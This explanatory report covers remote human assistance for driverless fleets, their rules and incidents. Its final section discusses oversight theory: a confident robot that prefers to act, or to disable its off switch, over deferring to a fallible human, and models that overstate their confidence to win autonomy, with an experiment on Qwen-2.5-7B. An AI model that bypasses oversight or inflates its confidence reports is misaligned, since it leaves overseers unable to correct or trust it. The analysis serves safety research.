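#### Who the agents are

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and none of the other six companies uses staff abroad. The Philippine agents must hold a local driving licence, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places its cars operate. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one. Motional also has a few agents without a US licence, because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. This suggests that a licence is an imperfect test of whether someone can judge a traffic scene on a screen.

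Working conditions also differ. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's agents take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, plus lunch, and a manager assesses each agent before the shift. Tesla's operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and software reassigns their work. These arrangements address the fatigue that can lead agents to approve out of habit, but none of the letters reports how often agents answer correctly or whether their accuracy falls towards the end of a shift.

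Zoox says it tracks how busy its agents are in real time. If demand rises too far, it can bring in more staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. Running fewer robotaxis reduces the number of requests for help, instead of leaving cars to wait in a longer queue.

### Trucks and delivery robots

Remote assistance for freight works similarly, but a truck on a freeway has fewer safe places to stop. At 65 mph it travels about 145 metres in five seconds, so it cannot depend on a quick answer. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe even if a remote specialist never replies. The company says that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate its trucks remotely, and it presents the lack of remote driving controls partly as a defence against hackers.

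California has allowed driverless vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds to make commercial deliveries since December 2019, if they have the same deployment permit as a robotaxi. In April 2026 it opened its roads to heavier trucks. A heavy truck must complete 500,000 miles of testing with a driver aboard and another 500,000 without one before entering commercial service. For vehicles that travel below 25 mph, the requirement is only 10,000 miles with a driver.

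Small sidewalk food-delivery robots come under separate state laws, some of which require closer human attention than a robotaxi gets. Ohio's 2017 law, for example, requires an operator to actively control or monitor the robot as it travels. That seems stricter than having an operator wait for the robot to request help, although a sidewalk robot can usually stop where it is without endangering anyone.

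### How these practices fit the four levels

The four levels of a competence-aware system (CAS) match some of this work well and some of it badly.

| Level | Closest practice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| l0, no autonomy | A Tesla operator drives remotely, or someone at the scene moves the car | Remote driving is slow and comes only after other options have failed |
| l1, verified autonomy | A Motional or May Mobility agent approves the vehicle's plan | The vehicle may still refuse to carry out the plan |
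| l2, supervised autonomy | A safety driver sits in a test car | Remote agents do not watch each car, ready to take over |
| l3, unsupervised autonomy | The car drives passengers without help | Remote staff may still be able to stop it |

The closest match is at l1. May Mobility's agents can approve a vehicle's proposal that may take it outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Pre-approved behaviour is close to what an autonomy profile contains. In a CAS, however, the human authority can extend the profile. As far as the company's letter shows, a May Mobility agent can only permit a single exception, and the company and its regulators decide the limits.

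When a remote agent suggests a new path, none of the four levels fits. The agent chooses what to do, as under human control, but the vehicle does the driving, as after an approval. A designer could add a level for this, but its transition probabilities would need to include the chance that the vehicle rejects the suggestion.

In a competence-aware system, the robot must accept a human's override, but in these fleets the vehicle makes the final decision about its own movements during remote assistance. This protects passengers from a careless or outdated answer. It also means that a human who correctly spots a danger may be unable to do much about it, unless the company has provided a way to stop the vehicle remotely, as California requires.

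These fleets have no remote supervision of the kind found at l2. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but take no part in a car's decisions until it sends a request. Waymo says its agents are not expected to notice when a car needs help. The fleets therefore share a weakness with a CAS running at l3: a car must recognise its own uncertainty to get help, and agents cannot give feedback on mistakes it does not report.

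### Whether the vehicles learn when to ask

Companies use records of remote assistance to improve their vehicles. Motional explains in its reply that it can use paths reviewed by its agents, combined with data from the car, as training data to reduce the need for help and share the lesson across the fleet. This resembles learning from corrections more than learning to predict when a person would approve or object.

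Motional also gives the only detailed figures on how requests have changed. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6 per cent by March 2026. This is strong evidence that the cars got better at handling such obstacles compared with other problems. Because the company gave only shares, the figures don't show whether the total number of requests fell. Motional credits better lane changing and avoidance, which are driving skills.

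Waymo says that improvements to its software have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, but it doesn't give a figure. The rate could have fallen because the cars drive better, because they cover more miles on easy roads, or because engineers raised the level of uncertainty at which a car asks. The simulated CAS in Amherst also needed fewer signals as it learned, but since these other causes could produce the same fall, the lower rate doesn't show whether Waymo's cars learn when to ask.

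To show that its fleet learns when to ask, a company would need evidence that its agents' answers change which questions the cars send later. None of the seven replies describes this, a model that predicts how an agent will respond, or a vehicle that asks for wider permission after a run of approvals. Some companies may have built these things without disclosing them, but the public evidence does not support calling these fleets competence-aware systems.

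The letters give more detail on how the remote agents learn. May Mobility looks for sessions that an agent could have handled better, rebuilds them as simulations and uses them for training. Tesla audits random cases and takes an operator off duty for coaching if it finds a gap in their knowledge. Waymo measures each agent's correctness and speed, and suspends an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained. These audits check human judgement independently, which a CAS does not do. A company could use them to decide how much weight to give an agent's approval when engineers expand what the cars may do alone, but it is also unknown whether any company does this.

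### The rules in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the rules set separate requirements for *remote assistants*, who advise the vehicle, and *remote drivers*, who perform part or all of the driving in real time.

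Both need training and a valid driving licence, and both must be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency workers. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have no penalty points for negligent driving. Those who drive heavy trucks may do so for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period on duty, but the rules set no limit on hours for lighter vehicles. The DMV told the Assembly committee that a foreign licence counts as valid, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can meet the licence requirement.

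Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. A 2024 state law called for a dedicated emergency line, but the requirement had not yet taken effect in December 2025, when Waymo left one emergency dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes during a power cut in San Francisco.

The new rules only slightly expand what the public can learn about remote help. Companies must now report each *immobilisation*, a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the vehicle or drives it, in person or remotely. The report must include how long the vehicle was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency response. A stop that a remote assistant resolves with advice does not count as an immobilisation, so the DMV will collect data on cases in which advice failed but not on how often vehicles needed it.

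The DMV can also now restrict a fleet's size, hours, area or permitted weather. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. In November 2026 it ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways after they had trouble with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then restricted its freeway driving across the country (AFP, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). In CAS terms, the regulator removed a permission from the autonomy profile, a step that gated exploration doesn't include.

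A further California law, known as SB 1246, will take effect on 1 July 2028. Its text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), contains these requirements:

- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence that is valid for driving in California.
- Companies must have enough staff to respond immediately to every request for remote support, unless a wider telecommunications failure prevents it.
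- Companies must send a technician immediately when a vehicle is stuck and needs help on the spot, or when emergency workers ask for one.
- A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after such a request.

An earlier draft of the law would have required remote assistants, as well as remote drivers, to be in the United States, with at least one of these workers for every three robotaxis, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. If all 3,000 of Waymo's cars had been on the road in California in February, the company would have needed 1,000 people on duty, compared with the 70 it had worldwide. The final law dropped the staffing ratio and the location requirement for assistants. Its opening section still declares that people who give vehicles "remote input" must be in the country, but the binding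 rule covers only remote drivers.

A fixed ratio of staff to vehicles would have been a crude safeguard, because a company whose cars rarely need help would have to employ as many people per car as one whose cars need it constantly. The duty to respond immediately is a better safeguard because it governs how quickly a vehicle gets a response. However, the law doesn't define "immediately" in seconds, and no fixed staff can respond at once if the whole fleet requests help at the same time.

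### Federal proposals and other places

The United States has no general federal standards for remote assistance, but Zoox operates under an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that expressly allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the regulator to investigate practices across the industry. When the inquiry's report came out, Markey's office also announced a forthcoming bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications and the latency of their connections, and would require companies to report on their operations. Latency is easy to measure, but when remote staff are giving vehicles advice, a latency standard may do less for safety than a standard for how reliably vehicles reject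 bad answers.

In January 2026, Markey introduced a separate bill, the AV Safety Data Act, which would require companies to report miles travelled, injuries and unplanned stops, according to his office. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to keep driverless vehicles out of the way of emergency workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

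Other proposals in Congress could limit state regulation. One, a draft House bill, would stop states and cities from regulating any automated vehicle whose maker has filed a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with the federal regulator. Smart Cities Dive reports that, under one reading of the draft, states might still be able to regulate vehicles already in use. Whether California could keep its rules on remote staff would depend on how broad that exception was.

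Some cities want more control over robotaxis. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill from November 2026 that would let Washington, DC, limit remote operators' hours, require operators to hold a driving licence and set a ratio of operators to vehicles. The bill would also cap each company's fleet at 200 vehicles.

Germany added remote approval to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. Every driverless vehicle must have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres remotely. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass an obstruction, it must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge the proposal. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. German law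 in effect requires verified autonomy for these rule-breaking manoeuvres, whatever the vehicle's record of past approvals.

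## When remote help is wrong, late or never requested

Remote help fails if an agent gives the wrong answer, if the answer comes too late, or if the car never asks. Nearly all the documented cases involve Waymo, but this doesn't show that its cars are worse, because it has far more driverless cars on American roads than its competitors.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires.

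The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Its investigation is still open. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

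The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this case to dispute the seven companies' claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Both are less likely because the agent was not in the Philippines, where Waymo has its foreign-licensed staff and slowest connections.

The case shows that the companies' claim is not true in general, and the type of question the car asked may explain why. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But this car was asking about what it was unsure of, so it had little evidence of its own to check the answer against.

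In an invented example, the car estimates an 80 per cent chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99 per cent of the time. If an agent says "No", Bayes' rule lowers the chance to about 4 per cent. That is still far too high a risk of driving past children boarding a bus, when waiting takes only a minute or so. If a second agent, equally accurate and making independent mistakes, also says "No", the chance falls to about 0.04 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake. Even so, a designer could keep the car where it is whenever a single answer contradicts its own estimate and the possible harm is severe.

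The wording of the question may matter too. Under verified autonomy, a CAS would have asked permission for an action, such as "May I pass this school bus?" The Waymo car asked about a fact, and its software decided what to do based on the answer. An agent who has to approve the manoeuvre might check more carefully, though nobody has tested this on the Austin case.

#### School buses before and after the repair

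Waymo cars had also passed school buses without any reported mistake by an agent. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 because a car had stopped beside a school bus and then driven around the front of it, close to pupils getting off. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped for a bus could set off again before the bus turned off its signals. Waymo had also designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.

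Waymo said it had completed the repair, a software update, in November 2025. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents that the regulator knows about happened after that. In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The January case shows one way such a repair can fall short. The car stopped correctly, then left because of what a person told it.

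Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). The NTSB is also investigating an incident in Austin on 25 March in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). The safety researcher Koopman expects the NTSB to take 12 to 24 months to issue its final report (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

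### A late answer in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stopped Waymo cars blocked some of the streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, by the company's count, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

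The city's emergency services had trouble reaching the company as well as getting past its cars, and a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The two accounts are compatible, because a count of successful crossings doesn't show how many cars got stuck or for how long.

The problem was that a large part of the fleet sent the same question within a short time, as in the earlier queueing example. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars misread the signals or that the agents gave bad answers. Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and would revise them for its larger fleet. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with less hesitation.

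In CAS terms, this moves some crossings from verified to unsupervised autonomy. If agents almost always confirmed that a car could cross, their answers added little and the change is sensible. But the change also removes a human check at junctions where drivers and pedestrians may be behaving unpredictably. A CAS could have made the same change by learning that the answer was nearly always yes, but only if it had collected enough answers at dark signals before the power cut. Dark signals are rare on an ordinary day, so it might well not have collected enough.

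When a request for remote help gets no reply, the companies usually rely on a minimal risk condition. Markey's office also notes that this assumes the vehicle can get to the side of the road without help, but a car waiting at a crowded junction may have nowhere to pull over.

### Construction zones on the freeway

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive through freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo describes 13 such events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six were in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones closing off a lane.

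The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures, so they treated closed ramps as ordinary ones. The cause in the Bay Area is less clear. Waymo reported that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If a car did recognise the zone and entered it to avoid something else, its planner ranked the dangers badly. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who said that one of the Bay Area cars "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". That fits conflicting priorities in the software better than a failure to recognise the zone, but it is one person's impression.

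A CAS could make either error. If its states did not distinguish an open ramp from a closed one, it would apply the permissions it had earned on open ramps to closed ones, as in the case of the icy sidewalk. If it ranked dangers badly, the fault would be in its costs, which the learning loop never changes.

An earlier recall, in May, involved a danger that the cars did detect. On faster roads, they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they had identified as possibly impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) lists 3,791 affected units. A detector that recognises unfamiliar scenes would not have solved this, because the fault was in how the cars responded.

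| Event | What the car registered | What it did | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded lanes, recall in May | Possibly impassable water | Slowed but might not stop | Limited where the cars could operate; updated maps |
| Phoenix, April | No closure | Drove past closure signs into work zones | Restricted freeway driving; improved its response to planned closures |
| Bay Area, 18 May | No work zone, or one that it ranked below other hazards | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again; updated the software |

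Waymo's recall reports on the construction zones do not record whether any of the 13 cars asked for help. A car that did not detect the closure had no reason to ask, and one that detected the cones at freeway speed would have had to slow down sharply to get an answer before reaching them.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. In its July update to NHTSA, it reported that the cars now recognised construction zones better, prioritised them more appropriately and slowed down when they detected that they might be in one. It also expanded what remote assistants could do after a car had entered a zone, but that helps only if someone or something notices that the car is in the wrong place.

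### The freeway ban in November

Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the repair. Rivers reports that Waymo counted eight cases between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

Around the same time, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the technique, known in California as a traffic break. One or more police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass while workers clear debris or an accident ahead.

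Waymo has not publicly explained how its software interpreted the police cars. A planner with no state for a traffic break could treat them as slow vehicles to overtake, much like the tractor in the standard CAS example. Hogan argues that a person who had never seen a traffic break would still hang back, because driving depends on reading other people's intentions as well as on rules. The car lacked this ability to read intentions, and it is less clear that engineers can add it through a series of individual recalls.

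California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November, despite the corrective measures already in place (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway service nationwide, affecting the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering its whole fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo still had no remedy beyond staying off freeways. The company attributes the problem to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* had already argued in June that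 construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways. A particular arrangement of cones may well be unusual, but a car that drives on freeways every day will keep encountering new arrangements.

The other recall concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the car moved because it could no longer see the officer, a planner could avoid this by keeping "an officer is directing traffic here" in its state for some time after the officer disappears from view. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

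### The safety record of the same fleet

These incidents come from a very large amount of driving. TNW reports that in June 2026 Waymo said its cars had driven more than 170 million miles autonomously and had 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, a reduction of about 92 per cent. By September the company claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

Waymo produced these figures and chose the human benchmark, but the difference is large enough that modest errors in the benchmark would not erase it. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate only about two deaths would be expected in 170 million miles.

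The crash record and the recalls can both be accurate because they mostly cover different events. Waymo reported no collisions in the November closed-lane events. Insurance Journal (2026) also reports no collisions in at least 19 illegal passes of school buses in Austin between the start of the school year and late January. Crash statistics would therefore leave out almost all of these events.

But a lack of collisions in a few cases is weak evidence that the behaviour is safe. If each of the 11 closed-lane events in October and November had carried an independent 24 per cent chance of a collision, the chance of seeing none would still have been about 5 per cent. The real risk may be far lower, but 11 events are too few to show that.

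Comparing the cars with people is harder still. In Austin, five human drivers illegally passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Waymo says that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If that means 2,000 a week over 20 weeks, the 19 illegal passes would be about one in every 2,100 encounters. But the passes are from one city and the encounters are from the whole country, so this rate omits any violations elsewhere. It also omits any that nobody recorded. The bus in the January case had cameras to catch drivers who ignored its stop arms, but buses in other places may not.

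The regulator made a similar point when it opened its investigation. School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* quotes the regulator as saying that incidents like this had likely happened before, because the fleet was already driving about 2 million miles a week.

For construction zones, it would be useful to compare the closures the cars handled correctly with those they entered. Waymo's June and July reports did not include the number of closures handled correctly. Total mileage is a poor substitute because most of those miles involved no closure.

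### What a log of requests leaves out

A company can evaluate remote assistance by reviewing the requests and checking the answers. This can reveal errors like the one in Austin and delays like those in San Francisco, but not the closed ramps in Phoenix if the cars never requested help with them.

Suppose that two fleets each meet 1,000 scenes in which a car needs help, and that agents answer 99 per cent of requests correctly.

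| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car asks | 900 | 500 |
| Correct answers | 891 | 495 |
| Success rate in the request log | 99% | 99% |
| Scenes in which the car needed help but did not ask | 100 | 500 |

Both fleets have the same success rate in the logs, and Fleet B appears more independent because it makes fewer requests. Better agents would barely help either fleet. If agents in Fleet A answered 99.9 per cent of requests correctly, the number of scenes without correct help would fall only from 109 to about 101.

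A competence-aware system's feedback record has the same gap. When a car enters a closed lane unsupervised, usually no one objects, so the system has no objection to learn from.

To find the missing requests, a company needs evidence that does not depend on the car noticing a problem. It can review a random sample of trips, but this is a slow way to find rare failures. Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week in February. If one ride in 100,000 had included a closure that the car did not notice, there would have been four such rides a week, and reviewers who checked 1 per cent of rides would have found one about every 25 weeks.

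Comparing every car's route with road agencies' lists of planned closures would be quicker. The Phoenix closures were planned, so checking against a complete list would have revealed all six events, regardless of what the cars had perceived. This check would miss traffic breaks, because police set them up on the spot. In the Interstate 280 case, the public evidence came from another driver, who filmed the Waymo car trying to get past.

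## Whether growing confidence weakens human oversight

As a competence-aware system (CAS) learns, it asks for less help. Its designers want this, but it also gives the human authority fewer chances to notice mistakes and less practice at correcting them, so that person may get worse at supervising the robot. Oversight could also weaken because the robot may have less reason to defer as its confidence grows.

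### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

In an invented example, the action is worth +10 to the human if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$. Acting at once then has an expected value of

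$$10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20$$

If the human always judges correctly, deferring is worth $10p$, because the human stops every bad action.

| $p$ | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect judge | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −11 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

The last column shows the gain from deferring over the better of the other two choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this gain is never negative when the human judges perfectly, and that it is positive whenever the robot considers both outcomes possible. The robot learns from the human's decision, but that information is worth less as the robot becomes surer. At $p = 0.99$, subtracting 0.2 for the human's time would cancel the gain.

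If the human makes mistakes, deferring can be the worse choice. Suppose the human wrongly stops 5 per cent of good actions and wrongly allows 5 per cent of bad ones. Deferring is then worth

$$0.95 \times 10p - 0.05 \times 20(1-p) = 10.5p - 1$$

and acting alone scores better when $30p - 20 > 10.5p - 1$, which means above about 0.974. With an error rate of 1 per cent the threshold is 0.995, and with 20 per cent it is 0.889. For a reviewer who approves 97 per cent of good actions and 86 per cent of bad ones, roughly like the testers of Claude Code, it is about 0.90. Better judges therefore give a confident robot more reason to defer.

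A robot that is completely certain has a reason to defer only to a human who never errs. This is sometimes the right result. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related finding by Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that acts on what it infers they want can do better than one that follows their instructions literally.

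The comparison depends on $p$ being correct. If the robot's estimate is 0.99 and the true chance is 0.9, the robot calculates an average gain of 0.3 from bypassing the fallible judge but actually loses 1.45 on average. A short record can produce this overconfidence. Under the counting rule from earlier sections, 38 successes in a row take the estimate past 0.974, and a robot with a true success rate of 92.5 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of such a run.

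*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain will defer so often that it is of little use, so designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. The argument also assumes that the robot has no other way to learn what the human knows. *The Veto Variable* notes that a robot that does have another way may prefer to disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

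*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that, when the human has limited rationality, a robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. The paper leaves repeated interactions to later work, but they matter for a CAS because an objection today can also improve the robot's later decisions. This makes deferring worth more than it would be in a single interaction.

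A CAS represents the human differently from how the robot in this game does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot treats the human's choice as a random event unrelated to whether the action is good, deferring is never better than the better of the other two choices. The planner in a CAS comes close to doing this, because the feedback profile gives the chance of an override, but an override does not lower the planner's estimate of how well the action would turn out.

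Deference in a CAS therefore comes mainly from the autonomy profile. This is sturdier in one respect, because the car can't use an autonomy level it lacks permission for, however confident it becomes. Once the person grants permission, though, little in the planner favors keeping them involved.

### Why a reward for autonomy encourages overstatement

Many systems ask a machine to report its confidence and let it act alone if the reported confidence is high enough. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that this encourages the machine to overstate its confidence if it gains from acting alone.

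They start with a scoring rule that rewards honesty. The *Brier score* penalises the squared gap between the reported confidence $r$ and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The average penalty is smallest when $r$ equals the true chance of success, $p$. Adding a reward for approval gives the payoff

$$V(r) = -w_C\,(r-p)^2 + w_A R\,q(r)$$

where $w_C$ is the weight on accuracy, $w_A$ the weight on autonomy, $R$ the value of the task and $q(r)$ the chance that the overseer approves a report of $r$. (The formula omits a term that the report doesn't affect.)

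Suppose the chance of approval rises in a straight line, $q(r) = a + br$. The best report is where the slope of the payoff is zero:

$$-2w_C\,(r-p) + w_A R\,b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = p + \frac{w_A R\,b}{2w_C}$$

With $w_C = 1$, $w_A R = 0.2$ and $q(r) = r$, the machine's best report overstates its chance of success by 0.1. If its true chance is 70 per cent, it does best by reporting 80 per cent, which earns 0.15, while an honest report earns 0.14.

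An overseer who knew the weights could subtract 10 percentage points from every report below 100 per cent. But a linear rule is a poor safety check because, in this example, a machine with a 30 per cent chance of success would report 40 per cent and get approval four times in ten.

Overseers usually set a threshold instead. Suppose they approve a machine when it reports at least a 90 per cent chance of success, with $w_C = 1$ and $w_A R = 0.04$. A machine whose chance of success is $p$, below the threshold, gains 0.04 by reporting 90 per cent and loses $(0.9-p)^2$ for inaccuracy, so overstating raises its score if $p$ is less than 20 percentage points below the threshold. A machine with an 80 per cent chance loses only 0.01, so it reports 90 per cent and is approved. One with a 65 per cent chance would lose 0.0625, so it reports 65 per cent and the overseer refuses.

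If the overseer really needs only a 70 per cent chance of success, a threshold of 90 per cent screens the machines correctly. If the overseer needs 90 per cent, no threshold works, because even a required report of 100 per cent would attract every machine with a chance of 80 per cent or more. For a required chance of $p_{\min}$, a threshold can screen correctly only if

$$\frac{w_A R}{w_C} \le (1-p_{\min})^2$$

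The limit is 0.01 for a 90 per cent standard and 0.0001 for a 99 per cent standard, so a smaller reward for autonomy is enough to defeat a stricter safety standard.

Lovén and colleagues' "trilemma" is that a machine cannot always choose the most valuable action, report its confidence accurately and also act without approval if some valuable tasks fall below the confidence threshold. Stated this way, the result follows almost directly from the definitions, because the overseer will refuse an honest report on such a task. The finding that the machine has an incentive to overstate its confidence is more informative.

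An ordinary audit may miss the problem. A machine might succeed on 99 per cent of easy tasks and 85 per cent of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If it reports 92 per cent confidence every time, its reports match its overall success rate and clear a 90 per cent threshold, but they don't show which tasks are hard. An auditor has to compare reports with results separately for each kind of task.

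#### The experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model. For each task, a program took up to 32 of the model's answers and picked the one with the highest payoff. The payoff combined the Brier score with a bonus for clearing the threshold. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. In an earlier run, they had asked the model to state its confidence, and it gave 100 per cent for 93 per cent of the selected answers.

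They ran 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the bonus, the threshold and the random seed. Without a bonus, choosing among 32 answers roughly halved the average Brier penalty compared with taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, the penalty was 41 per cent higher than with no bonus. On tasks where the model's true success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, about 66 per cent of the selected reports fell just above it, compared with 19 per cent when the program took the only answer available. The pattern was the same for two other models.

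These results confirm the effect of selection when a program applies this payoff. They are weaker evidence about what a model would learn, because the program had the correct answers and made all the selections. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the same effect in training.

#### Two ways out

One solution is *commitment*, in which the overseer decides in advance which tasks the machine may do alone, and the machine passes the rest to a competent delegate, such as a person. The overseer still has to enforce honest reports, because the machine would benefit from overstating its competence, and detecting this takes many outcomes. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an overstatement of 10 percentage points, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of a miss. For an overstatement of 1 percentage point, about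 60,000 are enough.

The other solution is *role separation*, in which a separate critic rates the chance of success. The critic gets no reward for autonomy, so its best strategy is to rate accurately. It must have as much information as the machine, and its average score can understate the harm from small errors. Doubling a small error roughly doubles the share of tasks the critic wrongly lets through, but may hardly change that score.

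A CAS already uses versions of both. The autonomy profile is a commitment about what the robot may do alone, and the component that predicts overrides learns only from the person's signals, so its training does not reward giving the planner more freedom. Engineers could undo this separation by training the whole system together to minimise total cost. In the Amherst experiment, a predicted override chance below 0.15 was enough to let the robot drive unsupervised. Training to minimise cost would therefore also reward low predictions, whether or not they were accurate.

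### Permissions that only accumulate

The rules of a CAS create a different problem, because gated exploration never removes a level of autonomy. In the 2020 version by Basich and colleagues, unsupervised action produces no feedback, so a robot that chooses to act alone stops collecting evidence that could justify revoking its permission to do so.

Suppose that in spring a delivery robot earns permission to cross a road alone. In autumn, the city moves a bus stop, and waiting buses now hide oncoming traffic. The owner would object to half of the crossings but no longer watches them, so the robot's estimate of the owner's reaction hasn't changed since spring.

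The 2022 version allows overrides during unsupervised action, but they may have little effect if the robot counts every unwatched trip as a trip without an objection. Suppose the robot has 16 clean supervised crossings and an override costs 30 at either level, with the other costs taken from the single-action example. Under the counting rule, the robot should return to supervision when its estimate of being overridden while unsupervised passes about 8.9 per cent. Two overrides are enough to reach that point after 20 unwatched crossings, but 97 are needed after 1,000.

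The human sets the robot's permissions and can reset them. Nothing in the design resists a reset, because the planner finds the best policy within the new profile. Basich has proposed lowering permissions after engineers modify a robot, and California's regulator did something similar when it ordered Waymo's cars off the freeways.

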